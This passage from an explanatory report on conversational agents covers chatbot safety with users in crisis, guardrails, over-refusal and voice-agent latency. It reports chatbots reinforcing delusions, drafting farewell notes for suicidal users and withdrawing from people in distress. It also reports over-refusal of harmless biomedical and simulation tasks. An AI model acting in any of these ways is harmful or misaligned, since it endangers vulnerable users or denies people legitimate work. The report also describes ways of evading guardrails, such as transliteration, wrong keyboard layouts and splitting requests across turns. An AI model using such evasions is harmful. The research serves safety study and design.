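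Moore and colleagues also tested the effect of length by restoring earlier parts of the conversations. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Longer histories also made GPT-5.4 show more delusion-related behaviour and discourage violence less often.

That seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-5.2 became more protective over Lee's 116 turns. The models differ, but the conversations probably matter too. Lee's transcript moves steadily towards an obvious delusion, so the warning signs get stronger as it goes on. Real users also discuss their work, their families and what to cook, and hundreds of such messages can make a warning sign less prominent. A model can therefore pass a test with a long, dramatic script and still miss the same danger in an ordinary conversation.

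Imitation of earlier replies does not fully explain the decline either. When Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour, another 100 messages still raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the discouragement of harm by about the same amount.

### Noticing distress but not acting on it

A model might fail to help a user in crisis because it does not detect the distress, or because it detects it but does not respond to it. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates these explanations. A language model played 30 fictional users, based on 40 reported cases, in 4,200 conversations with six models.

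Each user appeared in two versions. In one, the user became increasingly distressed over 16 turns and expressed thoughts of harming themselves or others in the last four. The other followed the same course but added a delusion, such as a belief that the AI was a god or that the user had a spiritual mission. The researchers counted an intervention whenever the model directed the user to professional, medical or social support.

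The delusion made some models much less likely to intervene when the danger was greatest. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, intervened at least once in the last four turns of 66% of conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the share fell from 37% to 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger of two Llama models instead intervened more often when the user was delusional.

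When the researchers asked the weaker models to rate the user's distress before replying, the models recognised at least moderate distress in 88% to 99% of the last four turns with a delusion, and in 94% to 100% of those without one. They could identify the distress but then replied as if the delusion were true. For example, someone who described self-harm as a spiritual step could get a reply about its meaning.

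Aquilina and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less likely to intervene once it has accepted the user's premises. If it has agreed for ten turns that the user is on a sacred mission, a suggestion to see a doctor no longer fits the conversation. Their data are consistent with this explanation: in delusional conversations, longer runs of accepted premises went with fewer interventions (a correlation of −0.44), whereas in the other conversations they went with slightly more (+0.26). The correlation does not prove the cause, and the researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis.

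Sympathy and agreement are easy to confuse. Clinicians advise acknowledging a patient's fear without endorsing the belief behind it. An agent can say "That sounds terrifying" to someone who thinks the neighbours are spying on them, and then ask whether they have slept or could call a friend. If it says "You're right to be on your guard", it sounds just as kind but supports the delusion.

Asking the four open models to assess distress before replying reduced harmful help overall, but most of that gain disappeared when the user was delusional. The models confirmed delusions less often when asked to look for delusional beliefs and then draft advice for the reply. However, OLMo missed 80% of the delusional turns, and the smaller Llama model wrongly flagged 62% of the turns with distress alone.

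### A hotline and a farewell note in the same reply

Newer models do best when the danger is obvious. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It tested dozens of models for 14 behaviours. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* says leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions.

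Most models were still too willing to help with tasks related to suicide, such as writing a farewell note, making practical preparations for death or writing fiction on the subject, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models are poor at detecting this distress and still help.

These requests are difficult because most people who make them are in no danger. Novelists write about suicide, and anyone may want to put their affairs in order. To identify those who are in danger, the model has to connect the request to what the user said earlier, perhaps many messages ago and on another subject. If it treats the request as an ordinary writing task, its training to be helpful leads it to fulfil the request well.

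Replies increasingly mixed protective and harmful content. For example, a model might urge the user to seek support and then supply the farewell note anyway. This is an improvement on older models, which more often produced only the harmful content, but a test that checks only for a hotline number would count such a reply as safe.

Mpathic, a company that builds safety tests with clinicians, found a similar gap in six leading models. For its test, fifty clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models generally handled explicit risk well but had trouble with subtler signs, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*.

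They did worse in a separate test on eating disorders, where users may present dangerous habits as discipline or fitness. If someone asks for a diet with far too few calories, an agent that helps them is being both agreeable and harmful. AI companies pay Mpathic to help improve their models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the models still need work.

### What simulated users can show

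Researchers can use simulated users to run experiments that would be unethical with people, such as giving a suicidal person a worse chatbot to see what happens. They can give several models the same history, add a delusion to half the conversations or replace one reply, and then compare the results. Such experiments can show that a model is capable of a failure, what makes that failure more likely and whether a new version has improved.

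Studies in which researchers choose the users and the dangerous situations cannot show how often the failure happens in ordinary use. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be several hundred thousand people. This estimate does not measure how many of them the chatbot harmed, since some would have been ill anyway.

It is also unclear how closely a language model can imitate a person in crisis. Transluce tried to make its simulated users more realistic by using anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found in real chats. Nicholls and colleagues had a person play Lee partly because they doubted that a model could keep portraying a gradually worsening illness over a long conversation.

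In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) created simulated users from the Reddit histories of people who often posted in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. Over 34 turns with a chatbot, these users' language became more delusional, while that of a comparison group stayed stable or became less so. But GPT-5-nano wrote all the users' messages, imitating five old posts by each person, so the change may reflect how two language models influence each other rather than how a chatbot affects a person. Shimgekar and colleagues make no clinical claims based on the results.

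Real transcripts avoid the imitation but have other limits. Moore and colleagues chose conversations that had gone wrong, from only 18 people. If GPT-5.4 gives a sensible reply in the middle of one of these old conversations, the person's next message still answers the original chatbot. The test can show that the new reply is better, but not whether it would have changed the person's mind.

Even a perfect transcript would not show a person's state of mind. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that two people can write similar messages while in very different states, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. It recommends asking people after a chat how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how strongly they want to continue, then tracking their sleep and behaviour.

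It also proposes that clinicians collect transcripts with patients' consent and link them to records of hospital admissions and self-harm. This data could help show whether longer chats make people worse, and whether abruptly ending a conversation with a distressed user also causes harm.

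## What do safety measures do, and where do they fail?

Developers can try to prevent harmful replies in four ways. They can have a program check the user's message before the model reads it, train the model to answer safely, have another program check the reply, and have the agent direct the user to a helpline or a person. All of these measures can miss something dangerous or obstruct someone whose request was harmless. Stricter settings usually reduce misses but increase false alarms.

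### Checking the user's message

A guardrail is a program outside the model that checks users' messages and the model's replies, and can block, change or redirect them. Most guardrails are small language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The first Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, was trained on about 14,000 examples, according to a list of guardrails in *TRACE* (2026). YuFeng-XGuard, from 2026, was trained on 2.8 million. It can also explain its decisions and apply risk categories that the designer adds.

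A guardrail's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful texts it lets through. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compares fifteen guardrails on Russian text, including requests disguised, for example, by transliterating them, typing them in the wrong keyboard layout or inserting symbols. The table shows both rates, in percent, for four of the guardrails.

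| Guardrail | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 2 / 5 | 13 / 13 | 3 / 16 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 3 / 8 | 5 / 15 | 0 / 26 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 3 / 10 | 3 / 21 | 0 / 43 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 7 / 38 | 24 / 16 | 5 / 69 |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro has an advantage on this test because its developers wrote it and used it while building the guardrail. The figures for replies are also rough, since only about 60 of the replies were harmful. But Llama Guard 4 (2025) also did badly in *RealGuard* (2026), where it caught 64% of harmful requests and 53% of harmful replies.

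Text changes that disguise harmful requests can also cause false alarms on harmless ones. HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless requests in plain Russian, but 26.2% of those typed in the wrong keyboard layout, a mistake anyone can make by forgetting to switch.

A more accurate guardrail would still miss some harm, because some dangerous requests look harmless on their own. A question about a pesticide's toxicity can lead to a reply that goes on to explain how to make the pesticide. A request for a farewell letter may be alarming only because of what the user said an hour earlier.

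### From flat refusals to safe completions

If the message gets through, the reply depends on the model's training. Developers used to train models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that this approach was brittle. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request was worded technically, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

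OpenAI's newer method, safe completions, focuses training on whether the reply is safe rather than on the user's intent. The model learns to answer harmless requests fully, to give only general guidance where details would be dangerous, and to refuse other requests while explaining why and offering alternatives. When GPT-5 received the technically worded question, it withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

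In the reinforcement stage of training, one score *s* measures how safe the reply is and another, *h*, how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a complete but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is 0, however helpful it is. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and earn 0.1. A safe partial answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6, so training favours it. Safe alternatives count as helpful even when they are not what the user asked for.

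Yuan and colleagues tested OpenAI's own method for the company by training two matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. Human reviewers compared the models' replies to 2,000 prompts on topics related to illicit behaviour. They rated 87% of the refusal model's replies and 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, which means they still judged about one in ten of the latter unsafe. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%.

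The remaining failures also became less serious. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although the two models differ in more than their safety training.

OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and needlessly refuses requests less often. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

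Some of the protection in a finished product comes from its system prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own website. An agent built on either model with a different prompt does not automatically get that correction, so its designer needs to test the whole agent rather than rely on Anthropic's results.

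### Checking the reply

A guardrail on the reply can catch harm that the request did not reveal. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes one that works while the model is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the reply so far is unsafe. It raises an alarm if the estimate is at least 0.975 after one token or at least 0.70 after two in a row, and the application can then stop the reply. The guardrail is harder to use when the agent is already speaking the reply aloud.

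With those same thresholds, its error rates varied between test sets. On HarmBench it missed 7% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged no safe ones. On WildGuardTest it missed 30.1% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 4.9% of safe ones, while on Aegis 2.0 it missed 7.9% and wrongly flagged 27%. A multilingual version missed 4.6% of harmful replies in English and 22.2% in Hindi.

A guardrail can also score well when its decisions depend little on the reply. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of theirs on 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guardrail flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. If it had been classifying the replies inaccurately, it would sometimes have done so, so it was probably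 classifying the prompt.

This happens because about 98% of the harmful replies in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the prompt was usually enough to predict the label. False alarms on the benchmarks fell by 38% after further training on replies written to correct this. Relying on the prompt would be especially damaging for someone who mentions suicide, because the guardrail would block a supportive reply as readily as a dangerous one.

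Designers often combine a guardrail on the user's message with one on the reply. HaloGuard 1.0, which checks messages, has a false-alarm rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. If it were combined with HaloGuard 2.0, using the latter's error rates on WildGuardTest, and the two made independent errors, only about 3% of harmful exchanges would get past both, but about 9% of harmless ones would trigger an alarm. In practice, more harmful exchanges would get through because both programs are likely to misclassify the same disguised or ambiguous text.

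### Handing the user to a person

Blocking a reply does not help a user who is in danger. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to define what an agent should do when a user may be suicidal. The agent should notice the signs, ask clearly and directly about suicidal thoughts, and guide the person to human care, while staying supportive and open about its limits as an AI.

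An agent needs to do more than give a helpline number. Under the clinicians' rubric, it loses marks if it gives an overwhelming list of resources or ignores what is stopping the person from seeking help. If someone says they are afraid to speak on the phone, for example, the agent should suggest a text line.

Agents can also pass a conversation to a different model. OpenAI routes parts of conversations that show acute distress to models it considers better suited to handle them. These models also point people to real-world crisis help.

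Testing whether a handover works is harder. VERA-MH uses simulated users and evaluates only the text of the conversation, so it does not cover pop-up messages or transfers to staff. It also cannot show whether a real person would call the number they were given.

### Why most alarms are false

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Belli and colleagues put this at 1.2 million people a week. The 0.15% is a share of users, not conversations, but it can illustrate a problem common to any search for something rare.

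Suppose that 0.15% of conversations involve a person at risk. A detector catches 99% of them and correctly passes 99% of the others. In a million conversations, it would produce these results:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1,485 | 9,985 | 11,470 |
| No alarm | 15 | 988,515 | 988,530 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,485 of the 11,470 alarms are real, or about 13%. The detector wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber real ones by nearly seven to one. For half the alarms to be real, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.15% of safe conversations. With HaloGuard 1.0's error rates, which come from a different task, about 3% of the alarms would be real.

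An alarm should therefore trigger a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. The agent can switch to a more careful model, ask the person directly whether they are thinking about suicide, or offer a helpline while continuing to talk. Ending the conversation or calling the police would need much stronger evidence. The VERA-MH rubric similarly rates a false alarm as having low potential for harm and a failure to respond to signs of risk as having high potential.

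A second check makes the alarms more reliable, but it also dismisses some real ones. If it were 90% accurate for both groups and independent of the first, 2,335 alarms would remain and 57% of them would be real, but about 150 people at risk would be dismissed. When the second check is a question to the user, some people will deny suicidal thoughts they have. The agent can respond less urgently after a "no", but it should stay alert for the rest of the conversation.

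### Checks that remember

Harm can build up over many turns, so a guardrail that reads one message at a time will miss some of it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls this problem Conversational Risk Accumulation. For example, a user might split a request for prohibited instructions into harmless-looking questions and put the answers together afterwards.

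Their guardrail follows three signals: how far the conversation has drifted from its original purpose, how much sensitive information it has accumulated, and whether the model is refusing less often. When the combined score crosses a threshold, they recommend responding in stages:

1. Warn the user and ask what they want to do.
2. Add obstacles, such as a confirmation step or tighter limits on which documents the agent can retrieve.
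3. Switch to a more cautious model or a stricter system prompt.
4. If the risk persists, end the session and keep a record for review.

A weighted sum of the signals did little to distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues measured how often a harmful conversation scored higher than a harmless one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On artificial conversations, the weighted sum reached 60% and a small neural network trained on the signals reached 92%. The network reached 93% on attacks that people had written.

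The threshold for flagging a conversation was hard to set. With a threshold based on artificial conversations, the network flagged all 1,000 ordinary chats in a sample. After the researchers reset the threshold using those same chats, it flagged none of them and still caught every attack in the artificial test. This is encouraging, but a fair test would need ordinary chats that weren't used to set the threshold. The network also did badly on some kinds of attack missing from its training data. When requests were split into fragments, it rated harmful conversations as less risky than harmless ones more often than not.

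A simpler approach, in which Qwen3Guard's smallest version reads the whole transcript, may work better. It ranked the human-written attacks above ordinary chats 99.7% of the time. However, the same results table lists a false-alarm rate of 100% when it catches 90% of attacks, and the two figures can't both be right. Designers should therefore test it on their own traffic before relying on either. None of these tests involved users in distress.

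OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry earlier signs of serious danger across separate conversations. A specially trained model writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If someone describes a plan to hurt a colleague on Monday and asks for the colleague's working hours on Thursday, a summary could reveal the connection.

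OpenAI's tests used conversations designed to be difficult. The table shows how much the number of safe replies rose after the updates. The results within one long chat reflect new training and policies, while the results across chats also reflect the summaries.

| | Within one long chat | Across chats, GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | +50% | +39% |
| Harm to others | +16% | +52% |

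OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so an increase of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The number of people who still received an unsafe reply would be very different in these two cases.

The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, but the average doesn't show how many contained a serious mistake. A mistake in a summary could affect a user's later conversations, for instance if the model mistook a novelist's research for a personal plan. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

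### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. An airline's conversational agent over-refuses if it won't tell a passenger how to pack a hunting rifle, which many airlines accept as checked baggage.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that older tests of refusal are nearly too easy for current models. It also notes that a single refusal rate can combine refusals from three sources: a classifier that stops the request, the model itself, and a filter on the finished reply.

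That distinction helps explain some conflicting results for Anthropic's models. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias. But in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), nearly every question about diagnosing rare diseases was blocked and returned an empty reply, which suggests that a classifier stopped the requests before the model began to write. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none of the same questions.

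The problem has shrunk but persists. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models can simulate environments in text. Fable 5 refused 80% of the benchmark's items and the later Fable 5.1 refused 41%, as did Claude Opus 5.5. Nearly all these refusals cited restrictions on cyber content. Only four of the 20 models tested refused any items, and all four were versions of Claude.

A low refusal rate is not always a good sign either. In *RefusalBench* (2026), DeepSeek R1 refused none of the prompts in their standard wording, including the borderline ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless biology prompts in that wording, which would make it useless to many researchers. A useful test has to include both harmless and dangerous requests and report the errors on each separately.

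Measuring refusals accurately requires reading the whole reply. A program that searched for typical refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, but judges who considered the full replies put it at 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal and then answered. The program undercounted Claude Opus 5's refusals because that model declines in a more conversational style.

### Withdrawing from people in distress

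An agent can also fail someone by politely disengaging. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. They had 43 mental-health clinicians and trainees play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from 2025. The client disclosed one new risk factor in each message, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The participants then judged each of the model's 829 replies.

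The model nearly always expressed sympathy and encouraged the person to seek help. It named a specific service, such as a crisis line, in only 41% of replies and invited the person to keep talking in 14%. By the seventh disclosure in a conversation, it was only 16% as likely to invite further talk as at the first.

Judd and colleagues argue that this could feel like rejection to someone who has turned to a chatbot because they could not confide in anyone else. They cite clinical research showing that asking about suicide does not put the idea into people's heads and may reduce suicidal thoughts. A better reply would give the helpline number and then ask what has happened today.

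The study covers one fairly weak model and five sequences of disclosures. Each turn added exactly one risk factor, so the study cannot separate the effect of more risk factors from that of a longer conversation. The model was more likely to acknowledge the risk explicitly in later turns, so it did not become less attentive in every way.

Stricter safety measures could make withdrawal worse. A guardrail that replaces every reply about suicide with a standard message ends the discussion just when the person has started to talk, yet the agent would still pass a test that checks only for dangerous content. Designers therefore need to measure both whether the agent avoids harm and whether it keeps the conversation open.

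### What the law asks of designers

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning agents that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts agents used only for customer service, such as an airline's booking agent.

As enacted, the law requires operators to do the following:

- Tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think it was human.
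- Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- Remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from them.
- From July 2027, report each year how many crisis referrals they have made.

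People harmed by a violation can sue. The referral rule makes sense even though screening for rare events can produce many false alarms, because showing a helpline number to someone who does not need it does little harm. The yearly count will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean either that an agent finds many people at risk or that it raises many false alarms.

Illinois had already gone further in August 2025. As Judd and colleagues note, it prohibited LLMs from providing mental health services.

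Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and other families filed their own suits that November. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam's death.

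## How fast must an agent answer, and where does the time go?

In conversation, people usually start to reply about a fifth of a second after the other person stops. A typical voice agent takes about a second, or several seconds if its model reasons or looks something up first. People dislike waiting more than about four seconds when speaking to an agent, but they tolerate much longer waits when typing and sometimes find a slower reply more thoughtful.

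### How people reply so quickly

*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages and found that speakers of all of them avoid both long silences and talking over each other. The average gap before the answer to a yes-or-no question was 208 milliseconds (ms). It ranged from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages that found an average of 59 ms. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average gap of 750 ms between question and answer in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia.

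These gaps are too short for a listener to wait for silence and then think of an answer. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, point out that a speaker needs at least 600 ms to prepare even one word. A listener also needs about 200 ms to recognise a silence, because some consonants contain silences nearly that long, and at least another 200 ms to react. They conclude that listeners predict how a turn will end and plan their answer while the other person is still talking.

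For *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled 30 hours of recorded conversation between pairs of people. When the speaker changed without an interruption, the new speaker typically began 151 ms before the first had finished.

Levinson and Torreira cite experiments in which gaps of 600 ms or more before a reply led people to expect an unwelcome answer. A passenger who asks an airline's voice agent for a refund and hears nothing for a second may therefore expect a refusal, even though the agent is only computing its reply.

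### Adding up the delay

In the most common design for a voice agent, one program transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes the reply and another program speaks it. The latency is roughly the sum of six parts:

latency = turn detection + speech recognition + network + time to first token + (tokens in the first phrase ÷ tokens per second) + time to first audio

Turn detection means deciding that the user has finished speaking. Speech recognition adds little delay after that, because the program transcribes while the user talks and only has to finish the last words. The time to first token is how long the model takes to process its context and produce the first piece of text. The text-to-speech program usually needs a short phrase to get the intonation right, so the model has to generate several tokens before the user hears anything.

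The table gives illustrative times in milliseconds. In the last column, the model first writes 400 tokens of reasoning that the user never hears.

| | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Turn detection | 300 | 300 |
| Speech recognition | 100 | 100 |
| Network | 100 | 100 |
| Time to first token | 350 | 350 |
| 400 tokens of reasoning at 80 a second | 0 | 5,000 |
| First phrase, 15 tokens at 80 a second | 190 | 190 |
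| Time to first audio | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 1,160 | 6,160 |

The first total is close to Twilio's target of about 1.1 seconds for a simple agent at launch. *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025), where Twilio gives this target, also sets an upper limit of 1.4 seconds. Twilio, which sells telephone services for such agents, divides the time differently and counts turn detection as part of speech recognition.

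A faster model helps much more when the agent reasons before answering. Doubling the speed to 160 tokens a second would save less than 100 ms on the direct answer, but about 2.6 seconds on the answer with reasoning. The user would still wait more than three and a half seconds for the latter. For the direct answer, the largest savings are in turn detection and the time to first token.

The length of the rest of the reply hardly affects the wait. People in the TurnBench recordings spoke about 205 words a minute, or between three and four a second, so a model that generates 80 tokens a second easily stays ahead of the voice reading its reply aloud.

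### Why silence is a poor signal

The simplest way to detect the end of a turn is to wait for a fixed period of silence, often 500 ms. This fails because people also pause in the middle of a turn. A passenger might say, "My reservation number is K7", stop to find the email, and then read out the rest.

Pauses within a speaker's turn are often longer than the gaps between speakers. In the TurnBench recordings, the median pause within a turn was 510 ms, while the median gap between speakers was 380 ms, excluding the many cases in which the second speaker started early. No silence threshold can separate the two, so an agent that replies after a short silence interrupts people who are still thinking, and one that waits longer delays every reply.

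*When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between delay and interruptions in six Turkish video calls with 578 turn ends and 633 pauses. 297 of the pauses lasted longer than 500 ms, so an agent that replied after 500 ms of silence would have interrupted the speaker at nearly half of them. To interrupt at no more than 10% of pauses, it would have had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn. With that wait in place of the 300 ms in the example above, a direct answer would take 2.24 seconds.

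Better detectors use more evidence, such as whether the words form a complete sentence and how long the person has been speaking. When Bayrak and colleagues added a language model's estimate of whether the turn was over, the delay fell by about 90 ms at the same rate of interruption. The gain was small partly because people often pause after a complete sentence and then add another. A passenger who says "I'd like to cancel my flight" may have finished, or may be about to say which flight.

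Even a good detector has to trade missed turn ends against false ones. In *BanglaTurn* (2026), a test on Bangla speech, a silence threshold was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. An existing detector, Smart-Turn v3, was right 69% of the time and a newly trained one 84%. The new detector would leave fewer users waiting, because it missed only 12 of 159 turn ends, compared with 82 for Smart-Turn. But it would interrupt more users, because it mistook 38 of 160 pauses for turn ends, compared with 16 for Smart-Turn.

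The strongest of the 14 systems in TurnBench detected 84.5% of turn ends, with a median delay of 368 ms. Full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time, do not need a separate turn-end detector.

### The slow replies that a median hides

When a detector misses the end of the user's turn, the agent waits until a backup timer runs out. Twilio warns that trained detectors can therefore lower the median delay but make some replies abruptly slower. Tool calls and busy servers also delay some replies much more than others.

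Suppose that 95% of an agent's replies take 1.16 seconds to begin and 5% take 5 seconds. The median (1.16 seconds) and the mean (1.35 seconds) are both low, but if slow replies occur at random, a user who receives 20 replies has a 64% chance of getting at least one slow one. Designers should therefore also report a high percentile, such as the time within which 99% of replies begin.

The same callers may also get slow replies repeatedly. According to Twilio, detectors are more likely to keep waiting when the caller has an unfamiliar accent, an irregular rhythm or a bad line. So an agent can have a good median response time and still be slow on nearly every turn for one group of callers.

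*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes a similar problem with OpenAI's servers. The dashboards' combined figures hid individual faulty machines, and some measurements mixed up different causes of delay. OpenAI's engineers found these faults by sending a share of real voice sessions to both the old and new systems, while users heard only the old system's replies.

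### Waiting for text

The user of a text agent waits for the first word of a reply, then for the rest to appear. Suppose an answer is 300 tokens long. One agent starts after 2 seconds and writes 25 tokens a second, so it finishes after 14 seconds. Another starts after 9 seconds and writes 100 tokens a second, so it finishes after 12. The first agent usually feels quicker, even though it finishes later, because the user can start reading sooner and 25 tokens a second is faster than most people read. The second is better when the user needs the whole answer before using it, as with a piece of code.

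Models now generate tokens faster, but many also generate far more before the user sees the first word. A model that writes 200 tokens a second but first reasons for 2,000 tokens keeps the user waiting 10 seconds, while one that writes only 50 tokens a second but answers directly can start almost at once.

The most powerful reasoning models often take several minutes to answer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI had been automatically sending some ChatGPT questions to slower models, but it stopped doing this for users on its free and cheapest plans and gave them a fast model by default. It also added an "Answer now" button that cuts the reasoning short. The Decoder says this was because most users did not want to wait.

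Tool calls lengthen the wait too. The airline's agent needs two calls to find a Friday flight. Suppose each takes 350 ms to produce the first token, 500 ms to write 40 tokens and 400 ms to get a response from the booking system. Together they add 2.5 seconds, which raises the voice agent's response time from 1.16 seconds for a direct answer to 3.66 seconds. The agent can't run the calls at the same time because it needs the route from the reservation before it can search for flights. Document searches and safety checks can add more time.

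### What delay does to users

In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to nine characters in virtual reality, including a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. A language model wrote the characters' replies, which came after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds, and each person experienced all three delays.

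When asked to name their favourite character, 31 people chose one that had replied after 1.5 seconds. When asked for their least favourite, 33 chose one that had taken 6.5 seconds. If speed had made no difference, about 18 people would have made each choice.

When nothing filled the silence, the characters that took 6.5 seconds to reply scored worse than the fastest ones on every measure, including competence, discomfort and willingness to talk to them again. Those that took 4 seconds seemed slower than the fastest ones but did not score significantly worse on anything else. The study could not test whether replies in under a second would score even better, because its system needed about 1.5 seconds to reply.

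Delay had a different effect on people who were typing. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with the help of GPT-4o. The first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and each person experienced only one of these delays. The ratings are averages out of 7.

| | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
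|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtfulness | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |

People also rated the replies more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19). Neither trust nor the number of prompts people sent differed significantly. The same model wrote all the replies, so the wait changed people's opinion of the answers without making the answers better. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

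The differences are small, and they do not mean that a chatbot should make everyone wait 9 seconds. Participants had no faster chatbot to compare theirs with and were paid to finish the tasks, whereas someone using a chatbot by choice could give up or switch to another one. A delay that makes an answer seem more thoughtful could also lead people to check it less carefully.

### Does it help to explain the delay?

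Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024), in *Explaining the Wait*, showed 194 people videos of a chatbot answering questions about astronomy. In some videos it replied almost instantly. In others the delay increased with the length of the answer, and was nearly 4 seconds for one typical answer. In half the videos, the chatbot explained its speed. The instant chatbot wrote that it was searching its knowledge base, and the slower one wrote that it was generating an answer with its latest AI model.

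The explanatory sentence raised average trust in the instant chatbot from 5.58 to 6.04 out of 7. It made no significant difference for the slower chatbot, where trust was 5.91 without the sentence and 5.81 with it, possibly because people already expect a chatbot to need time to write.

This is weak evidence about long waits, because viewers considered even the slower chatbot fairly fast and were watching someone else's conversation, so they didn't need the answer themselves. The researchers had also prepared the slower chatbot's answers in advance and added the delay, so its explanation was untrue, and an explanation can therefore make an agent seem more open without being faithful.

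### When a slower reply is better

Counsellors use silence deliberately. For *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten videos of counselling sessions and identified 289 moments at which the counsellor either paused or chose to answer immediately. Counsellors answered direct requests for information at once. They usually paused for 2 or 3 seconds before asking about something unclear, and for up to 16 seconds when the person was in great distress.

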